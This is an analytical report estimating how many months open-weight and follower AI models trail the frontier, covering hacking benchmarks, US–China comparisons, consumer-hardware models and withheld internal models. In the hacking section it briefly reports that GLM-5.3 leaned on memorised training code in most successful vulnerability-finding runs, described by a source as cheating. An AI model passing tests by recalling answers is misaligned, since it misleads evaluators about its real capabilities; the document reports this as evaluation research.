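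Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company attributes all of the improvement to additional training. That training multiplied the hacking score in the Japanese test by two and a half in two months. A lag in one ability can therefore shrink suddenly when a developer trains for that ability, in a way the general lag does not predict.

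### Memorised flaws and longer attacks

GLM-5.3 may have been further behind than its ExploitBench score implies. The security flaws used in ExploitBench are already public, as are explanations and fixes for many of them, so the Japanese institute can't tell whether a model worked out an attack or had seen it in training data. Closed models have the same advantage, but a follower trained several months later may have seen more of this material, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

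The security company Irregular found signs of this in a different test, in which it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model remembered from training played a part in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do this too.

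GLM-5.3 also did less well on longer attacks. Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios with several dependent stages, and it completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. In a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, but Astra is a newer model, so this doesn't give a lag. Earlier closed models offer a better clue, because Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in them, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 was more than eight months behind when its weights came out if it was only at the start of that progression, and the lag was shorter if it was further along.

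GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern in UK AISI's tests. Both models came within about four months of the frontier on standalone hacking problems but may have been further behind on attacks that require many steps.

### Epoch AI's six to seven months

Epoch AI estimates a longer lag in hacking than CAISI does, although both estimates are based on GLM-5.3. Barry used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built only from hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart's October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the October scores as follows.

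| Model | Release | Hacking index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | – | 171 |

GLM-5.3 ranks between the best closed models of March and April, which were six to seven months old when Epoch AI published the estimate in October. But GLM-5.3 was two months old by then. The lag from GPT-5.5's release to the release of GLM-5.3's weights is just over four months, the same as CAISI's estimate. The two organisations seem to agree about the model and differ only in which date they count back from.

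The choice of date also makes the October figures weak evidence that open-weight models trail further in hacking than in other abilities. The hacking lags are two or three months longer than the general lag of four months that Epoch AI found, but Epoch AI's figure is an average for January to May 2026, while the hacking figures are for a single day in October. On Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind at the end of July. If no better open-weight model by that measure appeared before 23 October, the general lag that day was also about six months.

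The two lags may have diverged since then. The general lag was only 93 days on 3 December because of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Moonshot AI had removed hacking data from that model's training, so it may well be no better at hacking than GLM-5.3. If so, and if no other open-weight model has passed GLM-5.3 at hacking, the hacking lag on that date was more than seven months, over twice the general lag.

Epoch AI warns that some scores on its hacking index come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3 scores 2 points below GPT-5.5 and 3 above GPT-5.4, so a modest error could put it above GPT-5.5 or below GPT-5.4.

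### Long tasks

Irregular and UK AISI both used long attacks, but neither measured task length itself. The evaluation group METR does this with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model with a four-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, with a higher success rate on shorter tasks and a lower one on longer tasks.

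Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open-weight models reach a given time horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as the best open-weight models can. When closed models can handle 12-hour tasks, open-weight models can handle tasks of about seven hours.

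The 4.4-month lag can't be stable, because Mozilla also found that the time horizon of open-weight models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If the lag was 4.4 months at the time of the fit, it would have been more than nine months a year earlier and would disappear within eleven months. Small changes in either trend would change both estimates considerably.

The data are also limited. Few of the newest open-weight models have results on private tests such as METR's, and Mozilla calls its own calculation simplified. Its example of a closed model with a 12-hour horizon, Claude Opus 4.6, was seven months old when Mozilla published the September edition of its report. The fit is therefore consistent with the longer lags on simulated attacks, but it doesn't support the idea that followers always fall further behind as tasks get longer.

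*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* applies the same measure to hacking. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 succeed on half of the tasks that take human experts a little over three hours. The open-weight GLM-5, an earlier model in Z.ai's series, is 5.7 months behind. The time horizon in hacking also doubles every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so GLM-5's horizon would be about half as long as the leaders', or roughly an hour and a half.

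In that study, the amount of text a model was allowed to produce made a bigger difference than the lag. The researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex a budget of 10 million tokens for the tasks it had failed, and its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that gain equals ten months of progress. Someone who spends heavily on tokens may therefore be able to do longer tasks with an older model than someone who spends little can do with the newest one.

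Epoch AI also tested six leading models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The closed models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with that. This is consistent with the view that benchmarks make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are, but a comparison of current models can't show how many months behind they are.

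### Websites, long documents, spatial reasoning and biology

Outside hacking, K3 trailed the frontier on some tasks but not others. Mozilla reports that it went straight to first place in a ranking of website code, where developers vote without knowing which model wrote what, so its lag on that measure was zero. In professional office work, K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, meaning graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The models' own developers ran most of the tests that Mozilla compares, so some of the results may overstate how good their models are.

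V4 Pro is clearly weak at handling very long documents. Mozilla lists a test of finding several facts scattered through a million-token text. V4 Pro found 41% of the facts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was two months older, found 89%. V4 Pro's lag on this test is therefore longer than two months, but we would need scores for older closed models to work out how much longer.

Epoch AI estimates a lag of about seven months in spatial reasoning, based on a furniture-assembly test. That is longer than its four-month average for general capability, though the two figures may not be measured from comparable dates.

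Biology matters just as much as hacking for misuse, but the evidence on it is much weaker. The safety nonprofit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That estimate is too vague to compare with the estimates for hacking, and it doesn't separate the two fields.

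CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biology questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how readily a model answers, which can differ greatly from its knowledge of biology. A model that answered every question wrongly would look more dangerous on this test than one that answered half of them correctly and refused the rest.

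## Chinese, American and small-model followers

Most of the estimates so far are for the best open-weight model, whoever built it. Counting only one country, company or model size as the follower can change the lag from a few weeks to more than a year.

### Chinese developers

Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every frontier model on its index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The comparison includes closed Chinese models, but they made almost no difference in 2025. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 145.28 in September, only 0.02 points above the score its open-weight Qwen3 Thinking had reached in July.

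For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and finds the last time the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The published range fits a lag counted from the release of the newest record-setting American model that a Chinese model had matched. For example, Qwen3 Thinking came out four months after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it beat. The lag is only 100 days if counted from the release of OpenAI's o3, the first American model to score higher than Qwen3 Thinking.

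The lag reached its 14-month maximum in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. It was also long at the end of the data, in mid-December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed the eight-month-old o3.

Epoch AI says the Chinese gap closely resembles the gap between open-weight and closed models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Yet it estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of only three months from 2023 to October 2025. One reason is that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model in summer 2024, which shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. The method behind the October estimate also tended to give shorter lags.

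In early 2026, Chinese models held the open-weight record most of the time. The four-month open-weight lag that Epoch AI found for January to May is therefore roughly the Chinese lag too, unless a closed Chinese model did better.

CAISI's eight-month estimate applies both to DeepSeek V4 Pro and to the gap between two trend lines, which CAISI fitted to the leading American and leading Chinese models. The American line reaches a given level about eight months earlier. If V4 Pro's 460-point deficit to GPT-5.5 represents eight months of progress, the American frontier would be gaining about 58 points a month, enough to multiply the odds of solving a task by 1.4.

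An earlier test shows that the Chinese lag can vary widely by task. In late 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. It scored 93.1% on the SMT mathematics contest, ahead of the three-month-old GPT-5 at 91.8%. On SWE-Bench Verified it scored 56.2%, behind the five-and-a-half-month-old Claude Opus 4 at 66.7%.

### How the gap could be 2.7% and eight months at once

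In spring 2026, when CAISI published its eight-month estimate, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the US–China performance gap had "effectively closed". It put the American lead at 2.7%, based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

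A percentage of an Elo-style score means very little, because the zero point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the models would be as good as before, but the gap would be 8.4%. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro on CAISI's scale is 58%. If Arena's points work like ordinary Elo points, a 39-point lead means voters prefer Opus 4.6 about 56% of the time.

Dividing the gap by the frontier's rate of improvement gives a more useful figure, the lag in months. The top American score on Arena rose by about 7.5 points a month in the 13 months after February 2025, when it was 1,405. At that pace, 39 points is about five months of progress. Stanford HAI's data and CAISI's therefore disagree by about three months, far less than "effectively closed" and "eight months" suggest.

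Timing explains some of the remaining difference. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after Stanford HAI had collected its data, and V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by only 199 points on CAISI's scale. The two sources also measure different things. A voter who asks an everyday question may get two good answers and choose the one that reads better, while CAISI's tests include hacking and software tasks that the weaker model often fails.

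Arena scores can also reflect practice for the test. A 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford HAI, argued that developers can privately test variants of a model, and that training on more Arena-style data raises scores on tests derived from Arena. CAISI's held-out tests are a better guide to how models handle difficult work than Arena, which is more useful for predicting which chatbot people will like.

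### Kimi K3: weeks or months behind?

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the model entered the Intelligence Index in third place. A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena's text leaderboard and cost 40% less. American officials and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to 12 months, and Axios suggested that this lead might have collapsed. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks".

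If one accepts the rankings, the release dates support a lag of "weeks". scaling01 notes that K3 came out 49 days after Opus 4.8, 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two gaps match K3's short lag on the Intelligence Index.

Those who disagreed thought K3 was at least four months behind, and more likely six. They relied on broader measures and expected K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. scaling01 estimated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would put K3 between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best closed models.

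Raschka's later calculation falls between the two camps. It puts K3 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. That count starts on 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Measured to K3's announcement, the lag was 84 days.

K3's scores on the indices differ less than these lags suggest. The highest score by a closed model on Epoch AI's index rose by only 3.5 points between 5 February, when Opus 4.6 came out, and 23 April, so an error of a few points could change a three-month lag to five months. The claim that K3 has "caught up" is harder to defend, because it depends on Arena votes and on an index weighted towards K3's strengths.

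Even a lag of a few months can matter. scaling01 estimates that the length of the software tasks AI can handle doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model five months behind can handle tasks only about 40% as long as the leader can.

Moonshot AI then cut its lag to 64 days at the release of K3.1 Pro, without building a new base model. Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that the company improved K3 with further training.

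### American open-weight models

By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. It scores 323 on the Progress Index, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. Ergo led the American open-weight models, and Raschka puts it about three months behind K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model.

Those three months are how long closed models took to get from Ergo's level to K3.1 Pro's, not how long American open-weight developers took to match Chinese ones. K3.1 Pro's weights had been out for 27 days when Ergo appeared, so American open-weight models reached Ergo's level at least 27 days after Chinese ones, and later still if another Chinese model got there before K3.1 Pro. No American open-weight model had reached K3.1 Pro's level by 3 December.

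Ergo also scores higher than Kimi K3, but it was 80 days further behind the frontier at release. Amazon released it four months after K3, and the frontier had advanced by then.

Amazon's own results fit a lag of about six months. Ergo beats both GPT-5.5 (April) and Claude Opus 4.8 (May) on 11 of the 12 tests in its table, and on the twelfth it trails Opus 4.8 by 0.3 points. The newest closed models are much further ahead on long tasks. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, Ergo scores 20.5, compared with 7.3 for GPT-5.5 and 72.6 for Claude Fable 5.2.

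OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the main American open-weight release of 2025, came out on 5 August and scores 139.64 on Epoch AI's index. The first closed model to pass that score was o1, on 17 December 2024, so gpt-oss-120b was 231 days behind. Given the margin of error, the lag could be anywhere from 127 to 327 days. Ergo's 175-day lag is shorter, but it comes from a different index, so the two figures are weak evidence that American open-weight models have gained on the frontier.

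gpt-oss was behind the Chinese open-weight models of its time as well. DeepSeek's R1 update from May 2025 had already passed it on Epoch AI's index. In CAISI's evaluation of K2 Thinking, the same DeepSeek model beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks, and gpt-oss won only the two hacking tests. It was still far more popular than K2 Thinking, which in its first month had less than 5% as many downloads from Hugging Face as gpt-oss had in its own.

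The 231-day American open-weight lag partly reflects OpenAI's decision about which models to release with open weights, so it doesn't measure what American companies can build. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 10 points higher, and kept its weights private.

### xAI, Meta and the leading three

A leading company considering a slowdown also has to watch its closed rivals. The table below compares several followers from 2025 on one index, using scores from Epoch AI's US–China data and release dates from its list of record-setting models. Each lag starts at the release of the first closed model with an equal or higher score.

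| Developer | Model and release date | ECI score | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3, 17 February 2025 | 138.7 | o1, December 2024 | 62 days |
| xAI | Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | Possibly o3-pro, June 2025 | A month at most |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 145.3 | o3, April 2025 | 100 days |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 5 April 2025 | 132.7 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 205 days |
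| OpenAI (open-weight) | gpt-oss-120b, 5 August 2025 | 139.6 | o1, December 2024 | 231 days |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had almost caught up by July 2025. Grok 4 scored higher than o3, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until a month later. For Grok 3, the lag depends on what counts as a release. xAI offered the model to users in February but opened it to software developers only on 9 April, when it was 113 days behind.

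The open-weight Llama 4 was Meta's best model, so its lag of nearly seven months applies to the company as a whole. Llama 4 was not a reasoning model, which probably explains much of the lag. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with six points a year for other models.

The Arena scores in Stanford HAI's report show a similar pattern for March 2026. xAI had 1,495 points, level with Google (1,494) and ahead of OpenAI (1,481). It trailed Anthropic by 8 points, or about a month of progress at Arena's recent pace. Meta had 1,335, below the 1,405 that the best American model had in February 2025, so it was at least 13 months behind. Stanford HAI attributes Meta's flat score to a slowdown in its releases. Meta's newer closed model, Muse Wonder, still ranked below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index in October.

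The three leaders can also be months apart. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* introduces an online tool that calculates the lag between any two groups of models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.93 to GPT-5's 150.00 and came out 109 days later. Anthropic was three and a half months behind if those scores count as a tie, and six months behind if it had to pass GPT-5, which it did with Claude Opus 4.6. A year later Anthropic held the record on the same index.

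### Models that run on one graphics card

Most people who download a leading open-weight model can't run it at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, and the best consumer graphics cards have about 32 gigabytes of memory. Holding the model would take 44 of those cards, or ten of the H200 data-centre cards that CAISI rented to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. Processing text would require additional memory.

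A model for a single consumer card has to be about a hundred times smaller. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes of memory. Storing each parameter in 4 bits usually loses some quality but reduces this to 13.5 gigabytes, which fits comfortably.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, is one example. It scores 130.7 on Epoch AI's general index, just above the 130.0 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model nine months before Gemma's release. The first closed model to score higher than Gemma was o1-mini, released six months before it.

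Gemma's score has a wide margin of error, from 123.9 to 133.0. At the bottom of that range, it would only have matched GPT-4, which was then two years old. Epoch AI's score comes from a copy on a hosting service, and a compressed copy on a home computer might score slightly lower.

This lag matters because it determines who can use a capability privately. Somebody who wants to run K3.1 Pro has to buy expensive hardware, rent it or use a hosting service. A hosting service can see requests and refuse them, and a company that rents out hardware at least knows who is paying. A government could require both to keep records or turn away certain customers. None of these controls apply when a model runs on a graphics card the user already owns. The same privacy that lets a hospital keep patient records in the building also protects criminals.

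If open-weight models trail the frontier by four months and models that run on a consumer graphics card trail it by a year, then for about eight months a capability is publicly available but most people need someone else's hardware to use it. This gap offers less protection against states and rich criminal groups, which can buy the hardware. It could also be longer or shorter for a particular skill, because Epoch AI's finding is about general performance. If the one-year figure held for hacking, a home computer could match Anthropic's Mythos Preview by about April 2027.

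## Unreleased models and the hidden part of the lag

Most of the lags above start on the day a closed developer released a model. The developer had the model before then, sometimes for months, so the lag also depends on which date one counts from. A capability can have four dates:

- the laboratory date, when a developer first has a model with that capability
- the announcement date, when the developer tells the public about it
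- the limited-release date, when selected outsiders can use it
- the general-release date, when any customer can use it or, for an open-weight model, when anyone can download it

Some of these dates may fall on the same day, and some capabilities never get a general release. The laboratory date is the hardest to define, because a model improves gradually during training. It could be the date when pretraining ends (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text), when staff can first use a version of the model, or when the model is finished.

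### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI showed its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, o3 scores 147.27 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No Chinese model had passed it by mid-December 2025, but the open-weight Kimi K2.5 passed it on 27 January 2026, with a score of 148.22.

K2.5 caught up 286 days after o3's release and 403 days, or more than 13 months, after its announcement. Using the longer figure means assuming that the version OpenAI showed in December was already as good as the one it released in April. The index doesn't show whether this is true, because its score is for the April version.

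The choice of date also changes the score gap. OpenAI had released o1, the model before o3, earlier in December 2024, and o1 scores 142.83. On 21 December, a follower would have looked 4.4 points closer to the frontier if measured against o1 instead of o3.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The company had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, which it had not done with earlier models. A data leak revealed the model's existence in March. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. The company decided against a general release, mainly because of the model's hacking ability.

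The first generally available model comparable to Mythos Preview depends on the ability being compared. For hacking, it was probably OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of UK AISI's expert-level exercises, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the next best model, GPT-5.4 (Digital Watch). Willison (2026) noted a week after the release that anyone could use GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos.

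Mythos Preview then improved without a new public release. UK AISI tested a later version, which completed the 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the later version was better than GPT-5.5 at that attack. But it also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. A developer can therefore advance the frontier without changing a model's name, and a chart of release dates won't show the advance.

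For general ability, the comparable model was Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 105 days after its staff began using it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Anthropic blocked Fable 5's answers in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would usually answer instead. The public therefore got Mythos-class coding ability in June, but not the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, so Fable 5 was not a late release of Mythos Preview.

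In September, OpenAI similarly planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). One model can therefore have different general-release dates for different abilities.

A government can also reverse a general release. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the department lifted the order (The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026)). Kimi K3 appeared 37 days after Fable 5 first went on sale and 15 days after Fable 5 returned.

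### One follower, six lags

The table below shows the number of days from three points in this history to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. For simplicity, it treats GLM-5.3 as having caught up at hacking, although the model scores slightly below both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's hacking index.

| Starting date in 2026 | Days to GLM-5.3's launch (14 August) | Days to GLM-5.3's weights (28 August) |
|---|---|---|
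| Anthropic's staff begin using Mythos Preview (24 February) | 171 | 185 |
| Anthropic announces it and gives partners access (7 April) | 129 | 143 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to everyone (23 April) | 113 | 127 |

The lag ranges from less than four months to just over six, even though the models and their abilities are the same in every cell.

### What withheld models do to Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI warns that its estimate of a four-month lag for early 2026 may be too low, partly because it can only score models with enough public benchmark results. Leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. In the May data, for example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician system as unreleased and without a score.

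A withheld model immediately widens the true score gap, but it doesn't affect the backward-looking lag until followers reach its level. Mythos Preview therefore doesn't affect the lag of Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in April 2026. That lag depends on how long OpenAI and Google had models of K2.6's level before releasing them in late 2025, which is unknown.

If closed developers hold every model for d months before release, and the frontier rises by r points a month, then dating models from when they existed in the laboratory adds d months to the lag and r × d points to the score gap. From April to November 2026, the frontier rose by about 2.2 ECI points a month. At that pace, a three-month delay hides about 6.6 points of progress, not much less than the 8-point gap Epoch AI measured between released closed and open-weight models.

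Missing scores can also make the lag look too long. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no ECI score in the May data either. If it would have scored above Kimi K2.6, open-weight models were closer to the frontier in late April and May than Epoch AI's average implies.

### How long developers usually wait

Companies rarely publish when they start using a model internally, so there is no good average for the delay between internal use and release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* puts it at "months" for every major model. Buck's post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, *How useful is the information you get*, gives two older cases, in which OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months.

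Both figures count from an early stage of development. The GPT-4 figure starts at the end of pretraining, when the model still needed further training. The ten months for o1 start in November 2023, when a forerunner known as Q* already existed, but Q* may have been much weaker than the model OpenAI released in September 2024.

Buck thinks companies now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, because competition has increased. He estimates that working inside a leading company is as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This estimate covers everything an insider learns, including how companies train models to behave safely, so it doesn't measure the release delay. Buck considers early knowledge of capabilities a secondary part of it.

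The delay still exceeded a month in two recent cases. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before its first partners did. Testers had GPT-5.6 for two months before OpenAI began a limited rollout, according to the newsletter article *Moonshot's Red Queen*. The US government had asked OpenAI to restrict that rollout to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

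Together with o3's 117 days, these cases suggest a delay of six weeks to four months. Adding that to Epoch AI's four months gives roughly five and a half to eight months from a closed developer's first internal use to the release of a comparable open-weight model. This is a crude sum. People wrote about these models because they were unusual, and developers may release ordinary upgrades much faster.

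The delay could grow again. Buck expects a company with a secure lead, for example because its own AI is speeding up its research, to feel less pressure to release its models. *Beware delaying public deployment* raises a similar concern about safety measures. If a developer holds back a model but continues its research at full speed, the gap between internal and public models grows.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

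The best current evidence that internal models are ahead of public scores is a joint statement of 5 December. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but both plan to move their own systems by mid-2027 to newer standards that don't share them.

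This ability had not appeared in any public benchmark score before the announcement. Both companies found weaknesses independently, so it is unlikely that one laboratory got lucky.

An earlier sign came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. Anthropic published them five months after its staff started using the model, which was still unavailable to the general public.

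The December statement can't be converted into a lag in months, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Some of the tested models may have since gone on sale, because both companies released new models in November. Even then, customers might not get the same ability, because both companies are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

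### Followers hold models back too

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 14 days after launching the model, and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after opening its service. These gaps are only the visible part of the delay, because Z.ai's staff must have had GLM-5.3 for some time before 14 August, just as Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before April.

Comparing laboratory with laboratory therefore means correcting both dates:

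lag between laboratories = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a follower releases its model four months after the leader. If the leader held its finished model for three months before release and the follower held its own for one, the follower's lab was six months behind. If both held their models for three months, the lab was four months behind, the same as the gap between releases. If the follower held its model longer than the leader did, its lab was less than four months behind.

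GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to tell which case applies. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June, so the company probably reached GLM-5.3's level between June and the launch on 14 August. Its laboratory was therefore probably three to six months behind Anthropic's, counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. The lag between public releases, from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.3's weights, was just over four months, well within that range.

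Leading developers probably wait longer than their rivals to release models. In November 2025, Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking* observed that Chinese developers release their models much faster than American ones, and guessed that Anthropic was the slowest, sometimes taking months. The article put the gap in raw performance at four to six months or more, counting models that the public could not use. A few weeks earlier, Epoch AI had estimated a three-month lag between releases. A difference of one to three months would fit with leaders holding their models longer, but the higher figure is a reluctant guess and the two estimates use different methods.

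### Which date to use

Governments that want to know how far one country's developers are ahead of another's need to compare when each side's models first reached a given capability in the laboratory. At present they can only estimate this gap, unless developers disclose those dates. The laboratory date also matters for theft, because a spy can steal a model's weights before its release.

Public dates are better for determining who can use a capability. Companies outside Anthropic's group of partners could first use a model with hacking ability similar to Mythos Preview's on 23 April, subject to OpenAI's safeguards. Attackers who wanted a copy that no developer could monitor had to wait until 28 August.

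The longest lag in the table above, 185 days, runs from when Anthropic had the capability internally to when Z.ai released weights that matched it. This is how long the capability existed before anyone could download it, but it overstates how far Z.ai's engineers trailed Anthropic's because it includes the time Z.ai held back a model it had already built.

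## Whether the lag has narrowed since 2023

The common claim that open-weight models were a year or more behind the best closed models in 2023 and are now only a few months behind usually combines figures from two different measures. Supporting it would require a single measure that gives both figures. Epoch AI introduces its findings on the subject by writing that open models are "getting closer" to the most capable proprietary ones, yet its estimate of the general lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

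### The year-long lag of 2024

The figure of a year comes mainly from a report that Epoch AI published in November 2024. Ben Cottier, its lead researcher, told TIME that the best open model performed as well as closed models, with a lag of about one year. The main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024.

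This method takes one closed model, finds the first open model that performs as well, and counts the time between the two releases. For GPT-4, the result is how long open models took to match it. That doesn't tell us how far behind Llama 3.1 405B was in July 2024, because by then Llama had also overtaken several closed models newer than GPT-4.

The month before, Fortune (2024) summarised the latest edition of an annual review by Nathan Benaich and his collaborators, which found that OpenAI's lead had largely disappeared. Llama 3.1 405B and several other models had equalled or narrowly beaten GPT-4o on some benchmarks, although OpenAI kept an edge in reasoning with o1. GPT-4o was 71 days older than Llama 3.1 405B, the same lag that Raschka gives for Llama. Llama 3.1 405B was therefore either 16 months or just over two months behind, depending on which OpenAI model it is compared with.

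### The whole period on one index

Epoch AI built its capabilities index (ECI) after 2024, but the scores it published in May 2026 go back far enough to measure the lag in 2024 and 2025 the same way. The table shows the main open-weight models that set a record for open models between April 2024 and December 2025. Each lag is the time between the release of the first closed model with an equal or higher score and the release of the open model.

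| Open-weight model | Release | ECI score | First closed model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | 18 April 2024 | 122.65 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 13.2 months |
| Qwen2-72B | 7 June 2024 | 125.71 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14.8 months |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 23 July 2024 | 129.05 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1.1 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 129.40 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 3.0 months |
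| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.13 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.86 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 142.19 | o1, December 2024 | 5.3 months |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.81 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.46 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |

On this index, the lag fell from over a year to a few months on a single day in July 2024, and it has grown since. Each new best open model was one to three and a half months behind at release until January 2025, and three to eight months behind from then until spring 2026. Averaged over every day, the lag also grew, from about four months in the first half of 2025 to six in the second half. For January to May 2026 the same calculation gives seven months, though Epoch AI puts its own strict average for that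 period at six.

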